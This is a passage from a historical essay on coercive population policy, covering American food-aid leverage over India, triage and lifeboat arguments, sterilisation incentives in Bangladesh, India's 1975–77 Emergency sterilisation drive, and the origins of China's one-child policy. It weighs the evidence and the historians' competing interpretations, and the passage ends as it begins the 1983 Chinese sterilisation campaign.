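Johnson was also angry about Vietnam. In February 1966 he told Freeman that aid to India could not be a "one-way deal" (LBJ Tapes' *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966)). Before Indira Gandhi, the new prime minister, visited Washington in March, American diplomats noted that they wanted India to do more to start peace talks (LBJ Library's *India and Southeast Asia* (1966)). That November Johnson complained to Freeman that Gandhi would get together with Tito, the Yugoslav leader, and "just give us hell". He said he did not want to write her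 foreign policy but wanted to know what the United States would get for its food.

None of these exchanges makes a shipment conditional on a statement about Vietnam, but Indians had reason to suspect a connection. American food aid to Egypt had ended in June 1965 under pressure from Congress, and officials cited greater moderation in Egyptian policies when they resumed it (JTA's *President Johnson Authorizes Resumption of U.S. Food Shipments to Egypt*). Bowles told Washington that well-informed Indians did not believe the official explanation for the delays, and that it perplexed his own embassy.

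Money and domestic politics also influenced Johnson's decisions on food aid. American grain stocks were running down, his party had just lost seats in Congress, and he wanted other donors to pay more. The release of another million tons in 1967 depended on how far those donors had matched American gifts (Rostow, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*).

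Population became part of the bargaining later. In October 1965 Bundy and Komer listed the interests to which Johnson could tie aid to India and Pakistan: the ceasefire, relations with China and the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons, and better economic and farm policies. They did not include birth rates. That December Johnson told Subramaniam that population was one of several subjects on which he would send proposals to Congress. In February 1966 he warned publicly that "man is losing the race" between population and food (Johnson (1966), in *Statement by the President on the Food for Freedom Message*).

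Gandhi and Johnson discussed population along with food aid in March 1966. No record of their conversations exists, but Johnson reported afterwards that her government saw the food and population problems as intertwined. Soon after going home, she accepted a committee's proposals for reversing a fall in IUD insertions. Prakash concludes that the Americans had clearly used aid as leverage. That is probably right, but Gandhi needed little persuading. As information minister, she had already urged the government to pay women who accepted IUDs, and the American pressure encouraged her to go further.

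According to The New Atlantis, a 1966 law made all American economic aid depend on cooperation over population. In 1968, however, State Department analysts concluded that Congress wanted much faster work on population, but only where a country asked for help and only in programmes "where participation is voluntary" (another State Department *Editorial Note*). The conditions limited what AID could fund, but they gave an Indian villager no way to complain if local officials ignored them.

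It is also unclear whether the short tether improved Indian farming. India doubled its wheat harvest in seven years, and Brown credits the conditions on American food. Bowles thought Subramaniam had been following the embassy's advice since 1964, before the short tether began, and the new seeds would have been attractive anyway. The political damage is easier to see. When the Americans demanded an end to the food zones, India already expected a record harvest, and Mainstream Weekly denounced the demand as a "diktat".

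### Triage and the lifeboat

Johnson bargained over India's food because he thought the country could be fed, but William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, thought it could not. In *Famine 1975!* (1967) they predicted that by the mid-1970s hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare. They proposed allocating aid by triage, as military surgeons do when they have too many casualties. The surgeons leave aside soldiers who will die even with treatment and those who will recover without it, and treat the rest.

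The Paddocks sorted countries into three groups. They judged that India, Egypt and Haiti could not be saved, that Libya could look after itself because it had oil money to buy food, and that Pakistan and Tunisia should receive American grain. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that there was "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of the Paddocks' plan. In January 2025, American officials also sorted countries into three groups, for exports of AI chips.

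Part of the reasoning is sound. If there is too little food, some people will go without no matter what the donor decides, and sharing it equally may save fewer lives than concentrating it. American food stocks had shrunk. But the proposal depended on the forecast of an unavoidable shortage being correct and on the brothers being able to tell which countries were hopeless.

Garrett Hardin, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made a more general argument in "Lifeboat Ethics" (1974). He imagined a rich country as a lifeboat with fifty people aboard and room for ten more, surrounded by a hundred swimmers. If the passengers take in all the swimmers, the boat sinks and everyone drowns. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and must decide which ten. Hardin concluded that they should take nobody, and that any passenger who felt guilty could give up their seat.

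Hardin applied the same logic to emergency grain. He argued that without outside help, a bad harvest cuts a population back to the number its land can support. With help, the survivors have more children, and the next shortage threatens even more people. Hardin cared how many people died, and he thought refusing aid would keep the total down because food shipments save lives now but lead to more deaths later.

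Events undermined the case for both proposals. Within about a year of the Paddocks' book, India was expecting more than 95 million tons of grain, and its wheat harvest soon doubled. India was central to their case, yet it belonged in a different category almost as soon as they had classified it. Food aid had helped keep people alive while the new seeds spread.

Hardin's lifeboat has a fixed number of seats, but a country's food supply can grow, and in most places it did. His claim about later births also fails. Couples in Pakistan and the Punjab had large families partly because they expected some of their children to die, so keeping children alive removed one reason for having so many. Women in Colombia and Thailand, two of the fast-growing countries Hardin compared with the United States, now have fewer than two children on average.

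Famine would not have slowed population growth much either. In 1970 the world was adding roughly 78 million people a year. At that rate, it would take a little over three weeks to replace everyone who died in famines in the 1970s, about 5 million people on the highest estimates. The historian Frank Dikötter puts the deaths in China's great famine at 45 million or more, which is higher than most other estimates but equals only about seven months of growth at the 1970 rate. Donors could have held population down by refusing food only if they had accepted far more deaths than any recorded famine has caused.

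No American administration adopted the Paddocks' ranking. Johnson kept sending wheat to India, and in 1975 the United States sold it about 800,000 more tons on easy terms (State Department's *Telegram 62875 From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*). The United States did hold back food from Bangladesh in 1974, the year of its famine, but it did so because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba, and American law restricted food aid to countries that traded with Cuba (Donald McHenry and Kai Bird, "Food Bungle in Bangladesh," 1977).

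### A secret study of population and security

In April 1974 President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a study of what world population growth meant for American security. Officials from several departments finished the study, known as National Security Study Memorandum 200 (NSSM 200), that December. It remained classified until the 1980s. The officials singled out thirteen countries for special attention, including India and Bangladesh. They hoped that by about 2000 couples worldwide would have only enough children to replace themselves.

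National Security Study Memorandum 200 mainly proposed more money for family planning, along with health care, schooling and better opportunities for women. It also recommended that the United States consider a country's efforts on population, as well as on food production, when allocating scarce grain under Public Law 480, and said American officials should "avoid the appearance of coercion". A government that needed the grain would have felt the same pressure even if the policy did not look coercive.

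The study also described a harsher view, which it attributed to a growing number of experts, that voluntary measures might not be enough and the government should start thinking about compulsory ones. The officials asked whether food should become an instrument of national power and whether Americans would accept rationing to help people who could not or would not control their population growth. They raised these as questions for debate and did not recommend a compulsory programme.

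President Ford's administration endorsed the study's main policy recommendations in November 1975, with some reservations. In a passage from a 1976 follow-up memorandum, officials described governments that paid people for sterilisation or gave large families low priority for housing and schools, and called such firm direction essential to an effective programme. The passage is troubling because it shows American officials approving of pressure by other governments on their own citizens. The New Atlantis quotes it to claim that the memorandum called for using control of food to impose population control on the world, but the passage does not support that claim. The United States never made population control a general condition of food aid.

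### Sterilisation and relief wheat in Bangladesh

In Bangladesh, people at the bottom of the aid system sometimes had to choose between sterilisation and food. By late 1983, anyone who agreed to sterilisation received 175 taka, about $7 and more than a week's wages for a farm labourer. Women also got a new sari, and men a lungi, a wraparound garment. Doctors, clinic staff and the person who brought in the client earned fees as well. Most of the money came from AID, and Betsy Hartmann, an American writer on population policy, estimated its share at 85 percent.

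Hartmann and Hilary Standing, a British anthropologist, investigated the programme in *Food, Saris and Sterilization* (1985). They found that operations increased in the lean months before the harvest, when poor families had the least to eat. The payment was the same all year, so hunger probably accounted for much of the increase.

Floods in 1984 made that year's lean season much worse. Hartmann and Standing collected reports that local officials were withholding relief wheat from destitute women unless they agreed to sterilisation. After the operation, some women received certificates showing that they now qualified for food. The wheat came from an international scheme for the most vulnerable, including women without husbands. A woman with no husband may have had little use for contraception, which suggests that officials wanted the operation for their records.

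Withholding the wheat was coercion, because the women were entitled to it and needed it. The evidence comes from aid workers and villagers in particular places, so it shows that serious abuse occurred but not how common it was. It also doesn't show that ministers or donors ordered the withholding.

American law forbade AID to pay anyone an incentive for sterilisation, so the agency defended the payments by describing the cash as compensation for travel, food and lost wages, and the clothing as surgical apparel. Some compensation was reasonable, since a labourer who missed several days' work could not easily afford the operation. But a new sari was also useful outside the clinic, and calling it surgical apparel did not make the offer easier to refuse.

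In a 1991 study of the payments, the demographers John Cleland and Parker Mauldin gave the donors a stronger defence. They found that most of those sterilised had thought about it beforehand, knew about other methods and were satisfied afterwards. Money often contributed to the decision, especially for men, but was seldom the main reason. They were more critical of the fees for recruiters, which had produced freelance agents who sought out poor men. Mauldin had spent much of his career at the Population Council, but these criticisms make it hard to dismiss the study as a product of loyalty to the field.

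Both accounts can be true, because a survey can find that most clients are satisfied and still miss what happened to a few thousand people during one flood. Withholding wheat was not necessary to find willing clients, since many Bangladeshi women wanted to limit their families. In the same years, field workers in the Matlab area were lowering birth rates by bringing a choice of contraceptive methods to women's homes.

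A woman who was denied wheat in 1984 had almost nobody to turn to. The local officials who wanted her sterilised also decided who received relief, and the foreign donors who paid for the programme had no office where she could complain. The donors learned of her case only if an aid worker happened to write it down.

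## India's sterilisation drive, 1975–77

Between April 1976 and March 1977, Indian doctors sterilised more than 8 million people, about three times as many as in the previous year. Roughly three-quarters were men. No law made the operation compulsory, and officials relied mostly on the targets, payments and camps they already had. But officials now faced heavy penalties for missing a target, and people who did not want the operation had lost most of their ways to object.

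### Targets, payments and camps

Madras was early in offering financial incentives. R. A. Gopalaswamy, who had served on the official inquiry into the Bengal famine, became the state's chief secretary in 1954 and introduced a programme built on them, according to Srinivasan's *Population Policies and Programmes Since Independence*. The central government added targets in the mid-1960s. It decided how far the birth rate should fall, set a number of sterilisations and IUD insertions to match, and divided the total among the states. Pelras and Renk (2022) report in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* that the formula took account of population, female literacy and past performance, though they could not find the formula.

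The IUD reached India in 1965, and its use spread quickly until women learned of its side effects. Officials then turned to vasectomy, which is quicker and safer than female sterilisation and can be done in a temporary camp. In July 1971 doctors at a camp in Ernakulam, in the southern state of Kerala, sterilised more than 60,000 men in a month, and other districts copied it.

The men who came to be sterilised were mostly poor and illiterate. The historian Marika Vicziany pointed out in 1982 that this is odd if they came because they wanted smaller families, since educated and wealthier people usually adopt a new technique first. Numbers also rose after poor harvests, as they later did in Bangladesh, and fell when the payments did. In 1973 the central government ran short of money and cut the payments, and sterilisations dropped from about 3.1 million a year to under 1 million. Officials who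 still had to deliver a fixed number of operations had good reason to turn to penalties, which cost the government almost nothing.

Before 1975, a minister of state and a government task force argued for legal compulsion, but ministers rejected it, and the stated policy was to rely on persuasion and incentives.

### What the Emergency removed

In June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, which threatened to remove her from office. On 25 June her government declared a national emergency. The constitution allowed this in cases of "internal disturbance", and the government itself decided whether one existed. Parliament had to approve the declaration within two months, but once approved, it had no end date. Gandhi took the powers to deal with her political opponents, for reasons unrelated to population, but within a year her government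 was using them against villagers.

Police arrested 676 politicians on the first night of the Emergency. Amnesty International estimated that the government jailed about 140,000 people without trial during the whole Emergency, including journalists, students and trade unionists. Censors controlled the press, and the government banned strikes and public gatherings, according to *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021). Newspapers could not report that police had rounded up men for vasectomies, and opposition politicians could not safely raise the matter.

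The courts remained a check on the government longer than other institutions did. Several high courts kept hearing petitions for habeas corpus, which requires the authorities to justify to a judge why they are holding a prisoner. On 28 April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four to one in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* that nobody could bring such a petition while the Emergency order was in force. During the hearing, Justice H. R. Khanna, who dissented, had asked the attorney general whether the family of someone killed by a policeman out of personal spite would have any remedy, and the attorney general said they would not. The case concerned political detainees, but the ruling also meant that a man whom police threatened to lock up for refusing a vasectomy could not count on a judge to release him.

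### The quota chain

Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son, held no government post, but in February 1976 he announced a five-point programme that included family planning. He toured the northern states, pressing their chief ministers for results. Some chief ministers risked losing their jobs if they disappointed him. The central government also now tied part of its aid to states to the number of sterilisations.

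Each state divided its quota among its districts, and several raised it first. District officials passed quotas on to individual employees, often by the week. Health workers and teachers usually had them, as did tax collectors and policemen in some states. Employees who fell short could lose pay, promotion or their jobs. Many employees also had to be sterilised themselves. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) mentions gold medals for successful district officers and police commissioners. The central government congratulated states that had passed their targets and urged them to continue, according to letters cited in The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University.

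Teachers with weekly quotas had to find people who would agree to be sterilised, and the state coerced people into agreeing by withholding services and benefits. Families needed a sterilisation certificate to obtain housing, irrigation water, a ration card or treatment at a public hospital. Hannah Johnson reports in *Questions of Ethics* that government employees with three or more children lost maternity leave and allowances until they produced a certificate.

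The anthropologist Emma Tarlo later read the files of a Delhi housing office and found that residents could also qualify by bringing in somebody else to be sterilised. The rule applied to everyone on paper, but those who could afford it paid a poorer person to have the operation in their place.

Officials counted operations, so nobody in the programme gained by checking whether a man understood what he had agreed to. Researchers who surveyed four northern states at the time found that recruiters called the operation simple and safe, and quietly told hesitant men that doctors could reverse it later. The researchers described the recruiters' mission as "Quick Catch". The programme's rules excluded unmarried people, those over 55 and couples with fewer than two children, but sterilising any of them counted equally towards an official's quota.

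### A permissive policy and an unfinished law

On 16 April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a National Population Policy. In Bucharest two years earlier he had put development first, but he now argued that India could not wait for education and economic growth to bring births down. The policy would raise the minimum age of marriage, promote girls' schooling and pay more for sterilisation. It also allowed any state that thought it "necessary to pass legislation for compulsory sterilization" to do so.

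Maharashtra tried to make sterilisation compulsory by law. Its bill required a man with three or more children to have a vasectomy within 180 days of the third child's birth, at the state's expense, and made refusal punishable by prison. If the operation failed and his wife became pregnant, the bill required her to have an abortion and him to have a second vasectomy. The central government sent the bill back for review without approving or rejecting it, and it had not become law when the Emergency ended.

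The bill's failure gave people only limited protection. A statute would have been brutal, but it would have stated who was liable and who was exempt. Without one, local officials decided for themselves, and Indira Gandhi could keep saying that all sterilisation was voluntary.

### Uttawar

The village of Uttawar lies about 90 kilometres from Delhi, in Haryana. Most of its people were Meo Muslims who opposed the programme, and officials feared that other villages would follow their example. In October 1976 someone cut the village's electricity twice, and police opened cases against residents for possessing firearms, according to Wikipedia's *Uttawar forced sterilisations*. The elders offered to bring men forward for sterilisation after the planting season, but the officials would not wait.

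Police surrounded the village at about 3 a.m. one day in November. Muhammad Yakoob, then in his thirties, remembered an order over the mosque loudspeakers for every man and boy over 15 to go to the school ground, and mounted police closing off the ways out (The Tribune's *Five decades after Emergency, echoes of fear, courage and resistance*). Another villager, Deenu, told Al Jazeera that police pushed him and 14 friends into vehicles and took them to a sterilisation camp (*India forcibly sterilised 8m men*).

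Wikipedia dates the raid to 6 November and reports more than 800 sterilisations, while MEL Magazine dates it to 24 November. Villagers may well misremember numbers after fifty years. But the accounts agree on the police cordon, the loudspeakers and the forced removals. An order covering 15-year-olds also violated even the programme's own rules.

### What the inquiry counted

The government that came to power in March 1977 appointed a retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, to investigate the Emergency. The Shah Commission's figures (1978) are still the official ones, and the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) reprints them by state. Years run from April to March. The last column shows operations in 1976–77 divided by that year's target.

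| State or territory | Operations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Operations, 1976–77 | Multiple of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Maharashtra | 611,000 | 562,000 | 833,000 | 1.5 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
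| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |
| Jammu & Kashmir | 9,502 | 31,000 | 15,794 | 0.5 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |

The health ministry's yearbooks give a slightly higher total of 8.3 million. Doctors performed 1.7 million of the operations in September 1976, or about 57,000 a day.

The multiple is a rough guide to coercion. Haryana's looks especially high partly because the central government had cut the state's target from 74,300 the year before. Maharashtra's looks low, but the state had already done nearly twice its quota in 1975–76. Still, complaints follow the multiple fairly well. Among 16 large states, Pelras and Renk found 3.1 complaints about family planning per 100,000 people in the eight states furthest above target, against 0.7 in the other eight. Complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people were six times as common in the first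 group.

In all, the commission heard of 548 sterilisations of unmarried people and 1,774 deaths linked to the operation. Pelras and Renk give 1,690 deaths from the same report and Sur gives 1,778, probably because they added up the state returns differently. All three figures amount to about one death for every 6,000 operations over the two years. Reported deaths per head were nearly as high in the low-excess states as in the high-excess ones, so haste and poor aftercare may have killed people even where officials used less force.

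The commission also received 9,566 complaints of compulsion and 110,701 reports of operations on people the rules excluded. Nobody knows how many of the 8 million were unwilling. In August 2025 a member of parliament asked whether government records separated voluntary from forced sterilisations, and the ministry gave only the totals.

### What the donors knew

Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, landed in Calcutta on 6 November 1976, the day of the Uttawar raid if Wikipedia's date is correct. The itinerary in the World Bank's *Travel briefs, India 01* (1976) includes lunch with Indira Gandhi, a call at the Ford Foundation and, on his last afternoon, a meeting with Karan Singh. His briefing papers had the National Population Policy attached, including its passage on compulsory sterilisation. His prepared arrival statement cited the $5.8 billion that the Bank and its lending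 arm for poor countries had committed to India, more than to any other country, but did not mention family planning.

The historian Matthew Connelly, who worked through the donors' archives for *Fatal Misconception* (2008), reports that McNamara came away pleased that India was at last dealing effectively with its population. Indian censorship may have kept him from learning about individual raids, but the policy was public and foreign reporters were describing the pressure. A lender on that scale could have asked about compulsion with little fear that India would break off contact.

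Singh and Vincent put the Bank's support for the sterilisation programme at $66 million between 1972 and 1980. That period starts three years before the Emergency and ends three years after it, so the figure does not show how much the Bank spent on the drive itself. Sweden's aid agency had added a $10.6 million grant to the Bank's first Indian population project, which built clinics and trained staff in two states. The United Nations population fund had signed a five-year agreement with India in 1974, worth about $40 million. Neither agency withdrew in 1976. In 1983 the United Nations gave Indira Gandhi one of its first two population awards.

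Al Jazeera also names the United States as a financial backer. American responsibility is easier to establish for the 1960s than for 1976, because the United States suspended most of its development aid to India after the 1971 war over Bangladesh.

The Bank said little afterwards, but in August 1977 it published *India's Population Policy*, a paper by one of its economists, Gulhati (1977). Giving his own views, Gulhati wrote that India's "brief flirtation with coercive family planning" was over and that the programme had suffered a major setback. He took the need to lower Indian fertility for granted and proposed better management, a bigger budget and more attention to the poor, but did not ask what the donors should have done.

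### Foreign funders or Indian politics

Historians disagree about who was responsible. Connelly stresses the foreign experts and foundations that promoted targets, incentives and camps for two decades, and argues that the whole movement put national population goals above individual dignity. On this view, the government carried out during the Emergency what Ensminger's consultants and others had already thought through.

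In a 1979 article, Davidson Gwatkin found that a state's distance from Delhi accounted for two-thirds of the variation in sterilisation numbers between states in 1976–77, though it had made no difference before. He read distance as a measure of Sanjay Gandhi's influence. Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, used the Shah Commission's archive to argue that officials saw sterilisation as a technical remedy for poverty, and that the politics of the Emergency then made it urgent. Vicziany and Prakash both emphasise the pressure already present before 1975. *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* likewise treats the Emergency as the culmination of earlier policy, although it notes one real break in the temporary shift of target from women's bodies to men's.

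These accounts explain different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Foreign money cannot explain why Haryana performed four times its quota of sterilisations while Kerala missed its own, since the same donors supported the national programme. It also cannot explain the timing, because targets and payments had existed for a decade without producing anything like 8 million operations in a year. Gwatkin's evidence is stronger on both timing and intensity.

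Sanjay Gandhi inherited a national system of annual quotas, a workforce that knew how to recruit for payment, and a camp that could sterilise thousands of men. He could not have built all this in the ten months before the drive stopped. Foreign advisers had helped to design and pay for the system, and few of them had asked how a government without opponents might use it.

### The election

In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, released political prisoners and halted the sterilisation drive. Her Congress party lost heavily in the March vote. Malkin wrote in *The Issue that Inflamed India* that mass sterilisation, "above everything else, cost Indira Gandhi the election." Pelras and Renk found that the states with the largest excesses were the most likely to turn against Congress. But those states also had more complaints of wrongful arrest and abuse of power, so the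 result cannot cleanly separate anger about sterilisation from anger about these other abuses.

The new Janata government issued a population policy in April 1977 that rejected compulsion outright. Sterilisations fell below a million that year. Voters had stopped the drive when the courts, the press and Parliament could not, but they had the chance only because the prime minister chose to call an election, which many observers think she expected to win.

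Parliament then fixed some of the law through a constitutional amendment in 1978. The amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, made an emergency lapse unless both houses renewed it every six months, and barred any government from suspending the right to go to court to protect life and personal liberty.

The people responsible were never tried. Parliament created special courts for Emergency cases in May 1979, but the government fell two months later and Indira Gandhi returned to power in January 1980. NZPA-Reuter's *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt* reported in March 1980 that her government had withdrawn the Shah Commission's report from circulation. Several officials whom Shah had criticised went on to successful careers. The member of parliament who asked about records in 2025 also asked whether anyone had received compensation,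 and the ministry mentioned none.

### Vaccination and violence

Some Indians still remember the Emergency as *nasbandi ka vakt*, the time of sterilisation. Government health workers recruited people for the operation, and government doctors performed it. The same health ministry began a national immunisation programme in 1978, and economists have since tried to measure whether people avoided that programme.

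Pelras and Renk used a 1982 rural survey to compare siblings. Children born after April 1976 could differ from their older siblings for many reasons, so the economists tested whether the gap was wider in states that had gone further over target, and found that it was. In a state that doubled its target, compared with one that exactly met it, the drive lowered a younger child's chance of having received any vaccine by about 14 percentage points, from a starting level of 84 percent. The chance of having the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus fell by about 7 points, from only 18 percent, which the economists estimate meant 6 million fewer vaccinated children.

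Comparing siblings is a good design because it controls for everything about a mother that stays the same over time, but it uses only 16 states. With so few, the triple-vaccine result among siblings could easily be due to chance, although comparing children within villages gives nearly the same estimate with more confidence. The published version of *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023) measures coercion by district and still finds the decline in vaccination.

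The effect may have lasted for decades. In *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, Sur estimated that average exposure to the drive lowered the share of fully vaccinated children by 8.1 percentage points in a 2015–16 survey, where the average was 32.1 percent. In his other paper, Sur found that exposure lowered the use of public health care by 18.6 percentage points, from an average of 44.2 percent, as people turned to private practitioners who often have no medical training.

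These later figures require more caution. Sur uses Gwatkin's finding to predict how severely the drive affected a state from its distance from Delhi. This method works only if distance affects health care today through sterilisation alone. Sur shows that distance did not predict sterilisations in 1975–76 or several measures of population and income. But Gulhati's table of Indian states shows that, before the drive began, female literacy was about half the national average in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan, both close to Delhi, and nearly three times the average in distant Kerala. Part of the effect Sur attributes to the Emergency may therefore result from an older gap in schooling.

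Singh and Vincent used police records from 1972 to 2013 to compare crime in Indian districts where the share of sterilised couples rose most in 1976–77 with crime in districts where it rose less. The two groups had followed similar crime trends beforehand. Afterwards, murders rose by 17 percent and reported rapes by 33 percent in the harder-hit districts relative to the others. Theft and most non-violent crime did not change, so a general improvement in police record-keeping is unlikely to explain the increases. Singh and Vincent acknowledge that more women may have reported rape, but murders are much less likely to go unreported.

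It is less clear how a vasectomy campaign would cause murders a generation later. Most offenders were younger than the men officials had targeted. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliation changed how men behaved at home and what their sons learned, and they find lower life satisfaction among men and more acceptance of wife-beating in the same districts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has observed the process directly, and officials did not choose at random where to push hardest.

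Singh and Vincent also found no sign that the drive lowered fertility, perhaps the most damaging finding about it. This is possibly because many of the men already had all the children they wanted. Gulhati pointed out in 1977 that the official count of couples using contraception in March 1976, just before the drive, included many near the end of their childbearing years. A quota that rewards officials for any operation encourages them to find the people whose sterilisation will prevent the fewest births.

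### Chhattisgarh and the Supreme Court

After 1977, politicians avoided vasectomy, and the programme shifted back to sterilising women. By 2015–16, 36 percent of women surveyed relied on their own sterilisation and 0.3 percent on a man's, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*. The central government abandoned its contraceptive targets in 1996, but many states kept them informally, along with the sterilisation camps. *India: Target-Driven Sterilization Harming Women* documented that five states still offered payments to parents of girls only if the couple could show a sterilisation certificate.

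In November 2014 a surgeon in Bilaspur district, in the central state of Chhattisgarh, sterilised 83 women at a camp in one afternoon. The state had honoured the surgeon earlier that year for performing 50,000 operations. Women from the camp began to fall ill within hours. A team from several organisations counted 16 deaths after sterilisation in the district that month (Population Foundation of India, 2014). Investigators disagreed about how much contaminated medicine and unsafe surgery each contributed to the deaths.

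By then a case about such camps was before the Supreme Court. Devika Biswas, a health activist, had brought it after a surgeon in Bihar operated on 53 women in two hours at a school, by torchlight. In their September 2016 judgment, *Devika Biswas vs Union of India*, the judges wrote that it was time to treat women and men with respect "and not as mere statistics in the sterilization program". They told the central government to work with the states to end the camps within three years, and asked the states not to set targets that might lead health workers to compel anyone to be sterilised.

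The request about targets left compliance to the states' judgement. In February 2020 officials in Madhya Pradesh, which had sterilised a million people in 1976–77, threatened to stop the pay of health workers who failed to recruit men for vasectomy. The state withdrew the order after the press reported it and critics compared it to the Emergency.

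## China's one-child policy

In 1983 Chinese medical teams carried out 20.7 million sterilisations, two and a half times as many as Indian doctors performed in the worst year of the Emergency. An election ended India's drive, but China went on limiting most city couples to one child, and most rural couples to one or two, until the end of 2015.

Compulsion in China began well before the one-child rule. In 1971 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for slowing population growth, and officials began a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". City women could not marry before 25, couples had to wait at least four years between births, and the limit was two children in the cities and three in the countryside. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, report that local birth planners kept records of each woman's pregnancies, contraception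 and often her periods. The planners harassed women with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions, and threatened to leave an extra baby off the household register, which meant no ration coupons and no place at school. Fertility, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates, fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978, according to Gu and Cai (2011).

### A missile scientist's projection

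Song Jian studied cybernetics, the mathematics of controlling machines, in Moscow and became one of China's leading missile scientists. He met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder on a visit to the Netherlands in 1975 and again at a conference in Finland in 1978. In a Wall Street Journal article carried in Chinese by Wenxuecity (2024), Olsder recalled telling Song how he and others had applied this kind of mathematics to birth rates, prompted by warnings that the world's resources were limited. The best known of those warnings was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a set of computer projections for the Club of Rome, an international circle of businessmen, officials and scientists. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh spent some twenty years studying China's population politics. Her *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) traced the policy's core ideas to Western science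 of this sort.

A population projection starts with the number of people at each age. For each later year, the modeller makes everyone a year older, subtracts the expected deaths and adds the babies expected from women of each age. Engineers use related equations to work out the adjustments that will guide a missile to its target. Song's calculations adjusted the number of children per woman to reach a target population size.

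In late 1979 Song began sending officials his team's results. The team projected that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080 if every woman had three children. It also claimed that the best population for China in 2080 was 700 million or less, and that reaching that level would require a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than to two.

A rough calculation shows how much the first figure depends on the assumed fertility. China had 987 million people in 1980, according to Wang (2016). A population stays level in the long run at about 2.1 children per woman, and a century holds about four generations of 25 years. With three children per woman, each generation is 3 ÷ 2.1, or 1.43, times as large as the last, and the total after four generations is 4.1 billion. With 2.7 children, roughly the actual level in 1978, it is 2.7 billion. With 2.3, Wang's figure for 1980, it is 1.4 billion.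 A difference of 0.7 children per woman therefore changes the total by 2.7 billion people. The calculation ignores the youth of China's population, which would raise all three totals, and uses slightly short generations, but neither changes the pattern.

Song correctly calculated what would happen if women had three children each, but the result was a poor forecast. Fertility had more than halved in eight years and was already below three, so the alarming figure assumed that Chinese couples would go back to slightly larger families and keep having them for a century.

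The leadership's more immediate problem was that a huge generation born in the 1960s was about to start having children. The government feared the population would reach 1.5 billion by 2000. It wanted no more than 1.2 billion, so that income per person could reach $1,000. China missed that population target even with the one-child policy, and had 1.27 billion people in 2000.

### Why the other experts lost

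Demographers lacked the standing to challenge Song. Red Guards had persecuted social scientists during the Cultural Revolution, while the army sent Song to a rocket base in the Gobi desert to protect him. He came back with access to computers and a powerful patron, Mao's trusted science adviser Qian Xuesen, according to UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). After years of ideology, China's new leaders wanted to base decisions on science, and a computer projection looked much more scientific than a report from the villages.

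Liang Zhongtang, a scholar from the northern province of Shanxi, argued at important meetings that many rural families could not imagine having only one child, but he lost the argument. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song's model rested on flimsy data, since China had no reliable population figures at the time, but hardly anyone was equipped to point this out.

Early in 1980 the *People's Daily* printed an article in which some of the scientists recommended reducing fertility to one child per woman. The Communist Party's Secretariat then arranged meetings on population. The economist Tian Xueyuan, who had worked on the projections with Song, took part and recalls drafting the report to the Secretariat. On 25 September the Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. Officials soon made the request compulsory for most couples. The letter also said that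 in thirty years the pressure might ease and China could adopt a different policy. This reassured people, but the limit would still continue unless the leadership chose to end it.

The scientists probably had less influence on the one-child policy than the publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* suggests. It says a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the making of population policy. Whyte, Wang and Cai report that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, and that Chen Muhua, the senior official in charge of birth planning, pushed hard for it. By the mid-1970s, officials were telling couples that "one is not too few, two is enough, three is too many". The number of women sterilised doubled between 1978 and 1979, to 5.29 million, mostly before Song had reported to anyone. Olsder believes that China would have adopted some population policy without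 his meetings with Song, though perhaps later.

Song's influence is easier to see in the choice between one child and two, which the desire for fewer births did not settle. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated that a two-child limit with long gaps between births could have lowered fertility to about replacement level. But anyone who accepted the goal of 700 million people would have needed fertility below replacement. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh also grants that the turn to scientific decision-making "helpfully broke a political logjam". How much each side contributed may never be clear, since the Party keeps its deliberations secret, as Yi Fuxian, a longtime critic of the policy, complained in the Taipei Times (2023).

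### The campaign of 1983

Fertility initially rose again under the new limit, in 1981 and 1982. Ma, a demographer who advised the state birth-planning commission, concluded that the tightening had backfired. One cause of the rise was a 1980 marriage law that made it easier for couples to marry younger than the 1970s campaign had allowed. The leadership ordered a sterilisation campaign to stop third and later births, though it could have loosened the rule instead.

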